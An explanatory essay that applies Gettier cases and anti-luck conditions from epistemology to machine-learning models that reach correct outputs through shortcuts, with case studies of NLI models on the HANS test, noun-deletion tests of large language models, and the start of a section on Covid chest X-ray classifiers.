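# Gettier Cases in Machine Learning: Models That Are Right for the Wrong Reasons

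## What a Gettier case is, and how the idea applies to a model

A Gettier case is a belief that is true and justified but is not knowledge, because it is true by luck. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two such cases in 1963. Philosophers have argued ever since about which kind of luck prevents a belief from being knowledge, and which extra condition on knowledge would rule out that luck.

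The same pattern occurs in machine learning. Engineers fit a program to a large set of examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the resulting trained model labels new images or answers new questions. The model can give the right answer for reasons that have little to do with why the answer is right. For example, it may respond to a mark that a scanner left on an image, or reproduce an answer that was in its training data. A user who sees only the correct answer and a good test score cannot easily notice this. The literature on Gettier cases has fairly exact terms for the problem, though philosophers developed them for people and some need adapting.

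### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

On the older analysis of knowledge, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. For example, a card player in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* correctly guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. The guess had a 1 in 32 chance of being right, and nobody would say that the player knew.

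In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that a justified belief can still be true by luck. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing P and correctly deduces Q from it is also justified in believing Q.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. The conclusion is true, and Smith believes it with good reason. But he plainly does not know it, because it is true of the coins in his own pocket, and he has no idea how many are there. In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns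 a Ford and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith picked at random. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is still true.

Bertrand Russell had come close to this much earlier. Griffin (2015) traces the idea to an example Russell gave in 1912, in which a man correctly believes that the late prime minister's name began with a B, but believes it because he thinks the late prime minister was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell's better-known example, which OpenStax's *Knowledge* reproduces, dates from 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, and happens to look at the moment when it is right. If the clock shows two and it is two o'clock, he has a true belief about the time and got it in a way that normally works, but he does not know what time it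 is.

Like the clock case, the case of the sheep in the field requires no formal deduction. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) uses a version in which a man called Roddy looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep, and believes there is a sheep in the field. The object he sees is only shaped like a sheep, but a real sheep stands behind it, out of sight.

In each of these cases, something goes wrong that would ordinarily produce a false belief (the clock stops, the president is mistaken, a dummy stands in the field), but an unrelated accident makes the belief true.

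### Luck that destroys knowledge, and luck that does not

The philosopher Alvin Goldman popularized a case with a different structure. Henry is driving through a county where a farmer has put up dozens of barn façades, flat fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, among a few real barns. Henry, who doesn't know about the façades, happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyes work, the light is good, and he is looking at the thing his belief is about. But he would have been mistaken if he had looked at almost any other apparent barn in the county.

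Duncan Pritchard named the two constructions *intervening luck* and *environmental luck*, and Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, explains them with an archer. In the first case, the archer shoots well, a freak gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. This is intervening luck, because something breaks the link between the method and the result, and the result is then restored by accident. In the second case, the archer shoots well and hits the bullseye normally, but every other target on the range has an invisible force field that would have repelled the arrow. This is environmental luck, because the method works normally but could easily have failed. The stopped clock is a case of intervening luck, and Henry's barn is a case of environmental luck. Environmental luck can also occur in a less strange setting, as in Kelp's example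 of a diamond expert whose test catches every fake except those made with a secret new technique. She draws one stone from a handful of these undetectable fakes, and it happens to be the only real diamond among them. Most philosophers deny that she or Henry has knowledge. However, Ernest Sosa grants Henry a basic form of it, and Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge as intervening luck does.

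Many kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge, as Peter Unger pointed out in 1968. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the varieties. The fact itself may be an accident, as when a bystander sees two cars collide and knows that they did. The knower may be lucky to exist, like the only survivor of a plane crash. The knower may also be lucky to have the ability to know things. For example, someone can know that a bullet hit them in the head if it just missed the regions needed for thought. Unger called this facultative luck, but *capacity luck* is a plainer name. A person can also be lucky to have the evidence. If a bank robber's mask slips for a second while the teller happens to be looking up, the teller still knows that the robber is the bank's president.

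In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter gives a grammatical test for whether luck rules out knowledge. A person may still have knowledge if it is a matter of luck that *the person has* the true belief, but not if it is a matter of luck that *the belief is true*, given how the person formed it. Philosophers call the second kind veritic luck, and usually count both intervening and environmental luck as forms of it.

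### Five anti-luck conditions

An *anti-luck condition* is a requirement that philosophers add to true belief to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Each of the five below can be used to judge whether the stopped-clock belief is knowledge, and each has known problems in other cases.

The *no-false-lemma condition* requires that a belief not rest on a false intermediate step. Smith's belief about the coins fails because he inferred it from the falsehood that Jones will get the job. A more careful version rules out only essential false steps, so someone who also has a wholly true line of reasoning to the same conclusion can still know it. The man looking at the clock fails the condition if his belief rests on the assumption that the clock is running. Calling that assumption a step in his reasoning is a little awkward, since he probably never thought about it. The University of Edinburgh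 (2024) also warns that a ban on all false presuppositions would disqualify many beliefs that seem to be knowledge.

The *causal condition*, which Goldman proposed in 1967, requires the belief to be causally connected in a suitable way to the fact believed, or to whatever explains that fact. Perception and memory provide suitable connections, and so does a working clock, whose mechanism keeps the hands matched to the time. The stopped clock does not, since its hands point to two because the mechanism stopped there, regardless of the actual time.

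*Sensitivity* is a condition for knowledge associated above all with Robert Nozick. A belief is sensitive if the believer, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. The man's belief is insensitive because, if it had not been two o'clock, he would have looked at the same motionless hands and still believed that it was two.

*Safety* requires that a belief formed by the same method could not easily have been false. In Carter's terms, the belief must be true in most nearby possible worlds where the person forms a belief on the matter in the same way. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone. The man with the clock would have formed a false belief if he had looked five minutes later, so his true belief is unsafe.

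Sensitivity depends on what a person would believe in the nearest situation where the belief is false, however far that is from the actual one, while safety depends only on situations close to the actual one. Pritchard gives the example of a man who drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his block of flats and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. If the chute is in good order, his belief is safe. It is also insensitive, because he would still have believed it if the bag had caught on the third floor. Most people would say he knows the bag is in the basement, which is one reason Pritchard prefers safety.

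Pritchard also counts a belief as unsafe if the method that produced it could easily have produced a different, false belief about the same question. This matters a good deal for machines. Suppose that someone works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers, and it displays 156. The resulting belief is unsafe because the same calculator could easily have led to a false belief about what 12 × 13 is. If we asked only whether the belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could have been false, it would seem trivially safe, because it is true in every possible world.

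*Success through ability* is the condition that the person gets to the truth because of a reliable skill and not because of something outside it. The man can read a clock face perfectly well, but he is right because of when he happened to look up. Another of Pritchard's cases shows why this condition is needed on top of safety. A man reads the temperature off a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper watches the readings and adjusts the heating each time, so that the room always matches the thermometer. The man's beliefs are never false and could not easily be. He still does not know the temperature, because the helper fits the temperature to the reading and the man's belief does not respond to the temperature itself. Pritchard therefore defines knowledge as safe true belief that a person owes, to a significant degree, to ability.

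The fake-barn case divides the five conditions in a way that the clock case does not. Henry uses no obviously false step, and the barn itself causes his belief, so he meets the no-false-lemma and causal conditions. He fails the safety and sensitivity conditions. The example of the archer on the range with force fields was meant to test whether Henry succeeds through ability, and Pritchard says he does.

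### Putting a model in the believer's place

Suppose an engineer trains a model to tell whether a photograph contains a sheep. Nearly all the sheep in the training photographs stand on green pasture, and nearly all the photographs without sheep show no pasture. The trained model's output depends on the pasture and hardly at all on the animal. The engineer tests the model on photographs from the same source that were kept out of training, and it gets 97% right. The model is then given a photograph of a sheep on green pasture, and it outputs "sheep".

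The model's output stands in for the belief, and reliability on test data stands in for justification. The method is the rule by which the model gets from input to output, including which input features affect the result. Treating reliability as justification follows a well-established theory, process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. A reliably formed belief can still be a Gettier case. In an example by William Harper in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith has every reliable indication that Jones owns a Ford, namely a Pinto. At noon a bomb vaporizes the Pinto, and at the same instant Jones wins a Ford Falcon in the state lottery. An hour later, Smith's reliably formed belief that Jones owns a Ford is true only by accident.

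Nearby possibilities are the hardest item to translate, because there are several candidates. They could be other inputs that the model might easily have received, or altered copies of the same input. They could also be other models that the same training procedure might easily have produced. For the first two, the conditions have a compact form. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x and y(x) for the correct answer:

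- Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y(x) when x is a random draw from the test data.
- The output on x is safe if it is correct and f(x′) = y(x′) for nearly every input x′ near x.
- The output on x is sensitive if, at the nearest x′ where y(x′) differs from y(x), the output f(x′) differs from f(x) as well.

The correct answer may change from x to x′, which is the lesson of the broken calculator. What stays fixed is f.

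High accuracy does not guarantee either of the other two. Pritchard uses a lottery to make the corresponding point about people. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge draw and believes, purely from the odds, that it has lost is almost certainly right but does not know it, since only a few numbered balls would have had to fall differently for the ticket to win. Someone who reads the result in a reliable newspaper does know, even though a misprint may well be more likely than a win. Whether a belief is knowledge depends on how much would have to change for it to be false, which a percentage does not measure.

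In the sheep example, the engineer can check sensitivity by erasing the sheep from the photograph and leaving the grass. The model still outputs "sheep", so its original output was insensitive. Safety depends on which cases count as nearby. If all the photographs the model will receive come from the same source as the training data, where an empty pasture almost never turns up, then nearly every nearby output is correct and the safety condition may well hold. The model is then like a clock stopped at two whose owner, out of habit, only checks it at two. It would make errors on photographs of golf courses or of sheep on beaches.

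Machine-learning researchers have their own terms for the parts of this example. A *spurious correlation* is an association in a set of data between the correct answer and a feature that plays no part in making it correct. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation, so it does well on data like the training data but fails when the correlation no longer holds. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is later used on. The sheep model's shortcut works because of the spurious correlation between sheep and pasture, and the move to beaches is a distribution shift.

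The distinction between kinds of luck is harder to apply to a model. A single correct output from the sheep model resembles Roddy's belief about the field, since something other than the sheep produces each of them. But Roddy was right through a one-off coincidence, while the model is right about 97 photographs out of 100, and it is odd to call such regular success luck. The accident, if there is one, seems to be that the photographs in use share a quirk with the training photographs. Environmental luck is easier to picture. It would arise if a different model did respond to the animal's shape, but the district was full of life-size plastic sheep that would fool it, and today's photograph happened to show a live one.

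Capacity luck also has a counterpart in machine learning. Training usually starts from random numbers, so an engineer may be lucky to get a model that has a good rule. If the rule is good, that luck doesn't undermine the outputs, just as the bullet's narrow miss didn't undermine the survivor's knowledge.

### The model, its user and its evaluator

So far the luck has been the model's, because its output was correct for reasons unrelated to the sheep. Two other parties can be lucky about the same photograph, and it is easy to confuse one party's luck with another's.

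Suppose a user of the model, a farmer, reads its output and comes to believe that there is a sheep in the field. The farmer is in almost exactly the position of Russell's man, with the model as the clock. The belief is true and the model's record justifies it, but it rests on the false assumption that the model detects sheep. This is a full Gettier case, involving a person and a belief in the ordinary sense. The model can also be right by luck when the user is not, and vice versa. A farmer who knows that the model detects only pasture, and that every pasture on this farm has sheep on it, can learn from the output that there are sheep in the field, even though the model uses a shortcut. Conversely, a farmer who picks at random among ten sheep-detecting programs, nine of them worthless, may end up with the good one. The model's output is then sound, but the farmer's belief has the same problem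 as Henry's belief about the barn.

The *evaluator* is whoever sees the score of 97% and infers that the model can recognize sheep. This belief is about the model's ability, not about any particular photograph. In the example it is false, so it cannot be a Gettier case, however good the evaluator's reasons were. It would be one if the model could recognize sheep but a pasture detector would have scored just as well on the test. The evaluator would then have a true belief and a good reason for it, but would have believed it just as firmly had it been false. The same score may still be enough for the evaluator to know something more modest, that the model will get about 97% of further photographs from the same source right.

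### The objection that a model has no beliefs

One may object that a Gettier case is by definition a kind of belief, and that a sheep classifier has no beliefs because it only turns input numbers into output numbers. Without a belief, there is nothing to justify and nothing that could have been knowledge but for bad luck. On this view, saying that a model is in a Gettier case is just a loose way of saying that it has a defect that hasn't shown yet.

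The objection does not apply to the user or the evaluator, who are both people. Most of the conditions can also be applied to the model without any claim about a mind. Safety, sensitivity and the causal condition each concern a relation between a method, a result and a fact. An engineer can erase the sheep and see whether the output changes without first deciding whether the model believes anything. Many philosophers do not require even people to be able to give their reasons in order to know something. Pritchard discusses the stock example of the chicken-sexer, who reliably sorts male chicks from female ones but has no good grounds to offer for the sorting. Externalists, who hold that the right sort of reliability is enough for knowledge, allow that the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male.

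The functional reading fits the remaining conditions less well. A false lemma has to be a step with some content, and an image classifier may not contain any such steps. A language model that writes out its reasoning, or that computes an identifiable intermediate answer, is a better candidate. Ability, on Pritchard's minimal account, requires a reliable disposition that fits together with the agent's other dispositions. Reliability is easy to measure in a model, but it is unclear what fitting together with other dispositions would mean for a program with a single task. The reply supports the claim that an output was correct by luck, in the same sense that a stopped clock is right by luck, but not the further claim that an output which passes every condition is knowledge.

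Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took the functional route for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. They count a model as believing a proposition when it assigns the proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. (Raw probability would not do, they note, because most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.) They also define a stricter grade of belief, under which the model must believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. On that basis they translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge:

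- True belief: the proposition is true and the model believes it in the stricter sense.
- Justified true belief: it is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is at least partly interpretable. (They credit the original to Nozick, who is better known for sensitivity.)
- Knowledge as a basic notion that nothing else defines: the model has the proposition in its "knowledge bank".
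- Virtue: it is true, the model believes it, and what causes the belief aims only at truth.
- Predictive accuracy: the model probably has the first kind of knowledge both of the proposition and of its relevant consequences.

The choice of definition affects whether a model counts as knowing something. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So under the first definition, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the second, it does, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked. It also counts as knowing under the last definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" leads to correct predictions nearly all the time.

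Fierro and colleagues then asked philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they accept. Of 105 respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers, 36.2% computer scientists and 2.3% both, while 10.5% were neither. They rated plain-language versions of the definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Below, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

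| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic notion | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The groups are small, roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so gaps of a few points mean little. The wording may also have affected the results. The survey left out the requirement that beliefs be consistent with one another, which is most of what makes the first definition defensible, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the last definition put people off. Still, the virtue definition did best among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists, and it is the only one of the five designed to deal with Gettier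 cases. In the usual example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, and someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. The survey did not include safety or sensitivity.

Both groups mostly accepted that non-human entities can know things; 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists disagreed. They were less sure whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. Among philosophers, 33% wanted different definitions and 30% wanted the same one, compared with 44% and 34% of computer scientists. When asked whether language models knew anything in 2024, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 33% of philosophers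 said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of computer scientists. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have been to the models of the time rather than to the idea that a machine could know something.

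## Language models that judge inference by counting shared words

The sheep classifier was a made-up example. A well-documented real one comes from programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In a 2019 study, the best of four such programs got 84% of the answers right on a standard test. Yet it labelled almost any sentence that reused another sentence's words as following from that sentence.

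### The task and the data

In *natural language inference*, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair. Given the premise, the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

A standard dataset for the task is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 sentence pairs for training. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and when they needed a contradiction, they often used a word like "not" or "never". Habits like this leave *annotation artefacts*, patterns that predict the label only because of how people wrote the examples.

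Two research groups showed in 2018 that a classifier can exploit these artefacts without being given the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the test with a very simple classifier that uses only the single words and two-word phrases in the hypothesis. It got 54.3% on MNLI, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The accuracy above chance cannot come from judging what follows from the premise, because the classifier was never given it.

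### Three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both sentences. They suspected that models trained on MNLI would adopt three rules of thumb, or heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This wrongly gives "entailment" for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
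- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This goes wrong for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This goes wrong for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it. All three often give the right label, which is why a model might learn them. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right in about 89% of the cases where it applies. They counted 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic, so each of those is right about 95% of the time.

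Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, outputting "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern. Without those 133 pairs, the overlap heuristic is right about 94% of the time.

The heuristic's accuracy falls from 89% to about 82% (884 right, 189 wrong) when we exclude the subsequence cases. In the remaining pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but not as one unbroken run. All the overlap pairs, including the subsequence cases, make up only 0.6% of the training set, so the strict overlap heuristic can explain very little of a model's score on MNLI. If shared words matter more widely, it must be through a looser version of the rule.

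### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which a model that uses the heuristics must get half of the questions wrong. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 across the three heuristics. One template produces premises like "The lawyer by the actor ran", paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

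Several features of HANS are meant to make the test fair. Either noun in a sentence could plausibly do what the verb describes, because a model could otherwise reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without using the premise. Where an example depends on a particular verb construction, HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction needed. HANS has only two labels, so an output of either "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as "non-entailment".

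They trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN uses a diagram of the sentence's grammar. BERT, then among the best models available, had already been trained on a very large amount of other text. When the correct label on HANS was "entailment", all four models got between 93% and 100% of them right. The last three columns below give their accuracy when the correct label was "non-entailment", where guessing would get 50%.

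| Model | MNLI test | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT averages about 55% across all parts of HANS, hardly better than a program that always outputs "entailment". Its 16% on overlap comes from only some of the templates. It got 39% right on sentences with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

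The problem is clearest in passive sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. BERT scored 100% on examples like the first and 0% on examples like the second, because it gave the same output for both. Its perfect score on the first kind therefore doesn't show that it could tell payer from payee.

People do not fail in this way. Crowdworkers got 76% on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%), which suggests that these heuristics did not cause their mistakes. Three linguists averaged 97%.

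BERT probably had the information it needed. Other research had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use this information when judging inference. To test this, they added 30,000 new HANS-style examples to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. Its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score barely indicated whether a model relied on the shortcut.

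But the retrained models had not necessarily learned what a passive sentence means. In two further experiments, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data. Whether they left out the passives that are entailments or the passives that are not, BERT got 0% on the missing kind. It had apparently learned to attach one label to all passives, which is another shortcut. It did better on subject-object swaps, scoring 100% even when the added data contained none.

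### Editing out the shared words

HANS consists of artificial sentences, and models may use overlap there only because nothing else is available. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for the same shortcut in ordinary MNLI pairs by intervening on the sentences. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict a label, each written as a short piece of code, and used statistical tests to narrow these to ten. The language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the label. If removing a pattern reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, they counted the pattern as one the classifier uses.

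BERT used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Three of the patterns were loose versions of word overlap, and removing them lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. This suggests that shared words affect outputs on many more pairs than the 0.6% where the strict heuristic applies.

The size of the effect is less certain. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the figures are upper limits for any one of them. A human reviewer also checked 50 of the rewritten pairs and found that 5 no longer fit their original label. A good classifier should give the original label a lower probability for those pairs, which could explain a fair part of the drop.

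A pattern in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. When a premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis a word like "never", the label is "contradiction" 83% of the time, the strongest association of the ten. Ravuru and Srivastava could not confirm that either model used this pattern. But their test had only 27 usable pairs and still showed an average drop of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that the models ignored the pattern.

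They also ran both models on HANS. On the overlap questions where the right answer is "non-entailment", BERT averaged about 10% (with large differences between training runs) and RoBERTa about 81%. RoBERTa scored only 30% on the subsequence questions and 41% on the constituent ones. Better pretraining had removed most of the crudest shortcut, even though both models were trained on the same MNLI data.

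### Large language models in 2026

Large language models have since replaced the models of 2019, and they can do the task without any training on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight of them in November 2026. They deleted information that a person would need to do the task. Without its nouns, "The judge was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the", and "The actor paid the judge" becomes "The paid the". Nobody could say whether the second follows from the first. If a model still does well on such pairs, it must be using something else.

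They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

For example, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI drops from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance is 33.3%, so it keeps 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. The comparison dataset was ANLI (Adversarial NLI), which has fewer artefacts because its writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled strong models.

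| Model | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Most of the figures include a correction, because many of the models favour one answer when the nouns are removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs, and without the correction it would appear to keep only 22%.

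Grok 4.7 is the exception, with nearly the same share on both datasets. Its share on ANLI is unusually high, while its share on MNLI is within the range of the other models. This is not enough to conclude that reasoning before answering removes the shortcut, because the result comes from one model on the first 400 items of each dataset, without the correction.

The models might have kept their accuracy because MNLI was in their training data, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between exposure and robustness. To test this, they made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitated the style of MNLI, 148 avoided its best-known cues, and 52 were natural pairs. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-avoiding ones (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes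 words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. This is fairly strong evidence that the models use shortcuts. The main weakness is that most items had a single annotator, and the cue-avoiding hypotheses also differed in other ways, such as being longer.

These cues lie mostly in the wording of the hypothesis, so the experiment does not show that large language models still count shared words. It also does not show that they cannot do the task properly, since all eight models got 93–98% on the cue-free items when the nouns were in place. A model may well use a cue when there is one and still be able to do the task without it.

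Word overlap does turn up in a newer test of logic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate the puzzles in *JustLogic*. Each puzzle gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model must say whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. In a revised version, they reported that their design was flawed because true and false statements always repeated or denied a claim from the paragraph, while uncertain statements came from elsewhere. A rule that checks for this overlap and for negating phrases can, without any reasoning, score 79.6% with the generator's symbols and 71.8% from the text alone. Seven of the ten models scored lower than 79.6%.

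Chen and colleagues then rescored each model on only the questions that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5, the strongest, fell from 88.8% to 83.2%, while Llama3-70B fell from 64.6% to 49.1%, so GPT-5.5's lead grew from 24 to 34 points. Human participants scored higher on these questions (77.8%) than overall (73.0%). The flaw generally inflated weak models' scores far more than the strongest model's, but Llama3-8B, one of the weakest, lost only 2.7 points, and DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest, lost 14.6.

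### Where the luck enters

BERT's output on "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" was correct only because the actor happened to be the one paying in both sentences. This was not intervening luck, since nothing broke down on the way to that output. Training favours any rule that reduces errors on the training data. Counting shared words did so, and the rule then worked as trained.

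The sensitivity condition easily excludes this case. The nearest question with a different answer swaps "judge" and "actor" in the premise, and BERT's output stays the same. The causal condition also excludes it, because who paid whom makes the answer correct but had no effect on the output.

Safety is harder to apply because it depends on which questions count as nearby. If nearby questions are those that differ by a small edit, the swapped sentence is nearby and the output is unsafe. If they are those a user is likely to ask, safety depends on the user. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough given the model's output. The heuristic would be wrong on about 11% of fully overlapping questions like those in MNLI, and on 50% of those in HANS. The HANS rate clearly makes the output unsafe. Whether the MNLI rate does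 too depends on the threshold chosen, but 11% seems to me too high for an error that "could not easily" have happened.

This case resembles environmental luck in that the model's success depends on which questions people ask, but it differs from the case of Henry and the barns. Henry's method would give him knowledge in a normal county, whereas the overlap heuristic would ignore who paid whom even if people asked only questions it answers correctly. Vandenburgh makes a similar point about models that rely on the wrong features in general. In typical Gettier cases the method is sound and the bad luck comes from outside, but here the method itself depends on luck.

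### Whether an 89% rule justifies anything

A Gettier case requires a justified belief. If a rule that is right 89% of the time does not provide justification, BERT's correct answer is a lucky guess, like that of the card player who names the jack of hearts, though the odds of being right are much better.

Under process reliabilism, the word-overlap rule seems to provide justification, since it usually gives a true result. The theory sets no exact threshold, but Vandenburgh is willing to count beliefs based on a model with over 90% accuracy as justified, and the rule's 89% is hardly different. But that figure depends on how we describe the rule and where we apply it. Accuracy is 89% for all fully overlapping pairs in MNLI and 82% for those where the words are not in one unbroken run. For the looser rule that at least half of the shorter sentence's words recur in the other, Ravuru and Srivastava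 found only 54%, in a sample where a third of the pairs were entailments. If people ask about "the actor paid the judge" and "the judge paid the actor" equally often, accuracy is 50%. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, and they have not agreed on a solution.

This may also be the wrong kind of reliability. Vandenburgh compares shortcut-based outputs to a much-discussed legal example in which a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the buses in the city. A court should not find the company liable on that basis, even though blaming it would be right more often than not, because the percentage does not identify which bus was involved. Similarly, a program that almost never reports a disease found in 2% of patients is right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs have no connection to who is ill.

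The overlap heuristic is a little better than that, because shared words are some evidence of entailment. But once two sentences share all their words, the only evidence left is the 89%, which is the same for every such pair. That figure would justify betting on "entailment" at good odds. I do not think it justifies the outright belief that this actor paid this judge, so BERT's own output is closer to a good bet than to a Gettier case. Someone who thinks statistical evidence is enough for justification will disagree, and can call the output a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

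The user's position is clearer, because it matches that of the farmer who relies on the sheep detector. Suppose that in 2019 someone used BERT to check statements against court records, knew of its 84% score, and had no reason to suspect a shortcut. If BERT's output led this user to believe, correctly, that the actor paid the judge, the belief was an ordinary Gettier case. A user who had read about HANS would not have been justified in relying on BERT here, so the same belief would not have been a Gettier case.

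An evaluator who concluded from BERT's 84% on MNLI that it could tell whether one sentence follows from another was wrong. In 2026, an evaluator may draw the same conclusion about OLMo 3 32B from its 89%, and the results on cue-free items suggest that the conclusion is true of this model, at least for fairly easy sentences. But the MNLI score alone is poor evidence of that ability, because BERT scored only five points lower while failing nearly every reversed sentence.

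## Chest X-ray classifiers that read the hospital instead of the lungs

BERT's overlap rule came from how people wrote the sentences in MNLI, and a similar problem in medical imaging came from how researchers collected their images. During 2020, many groups trained neural networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays and reported very good results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that most of the performance came from cues such as the lettering on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

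### Two collections of images

DeGrave and colleagues followed the usual practice of the time and took their Covid-positive and Covid-negative images from separate collections. The positive images came from a public collection on GitHub, whose makers had gathered 408 X-rays of 262 patients from scientific articles and other online sources around the world. The negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had published 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at its own hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could get every answer right by distinguishing cropped journal figures from NIH scans.

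A program that always answered "no Covid" would be right about more than 99% of these images, so accuracy is a poor measure. DeGrave and colleagues instead used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive image than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

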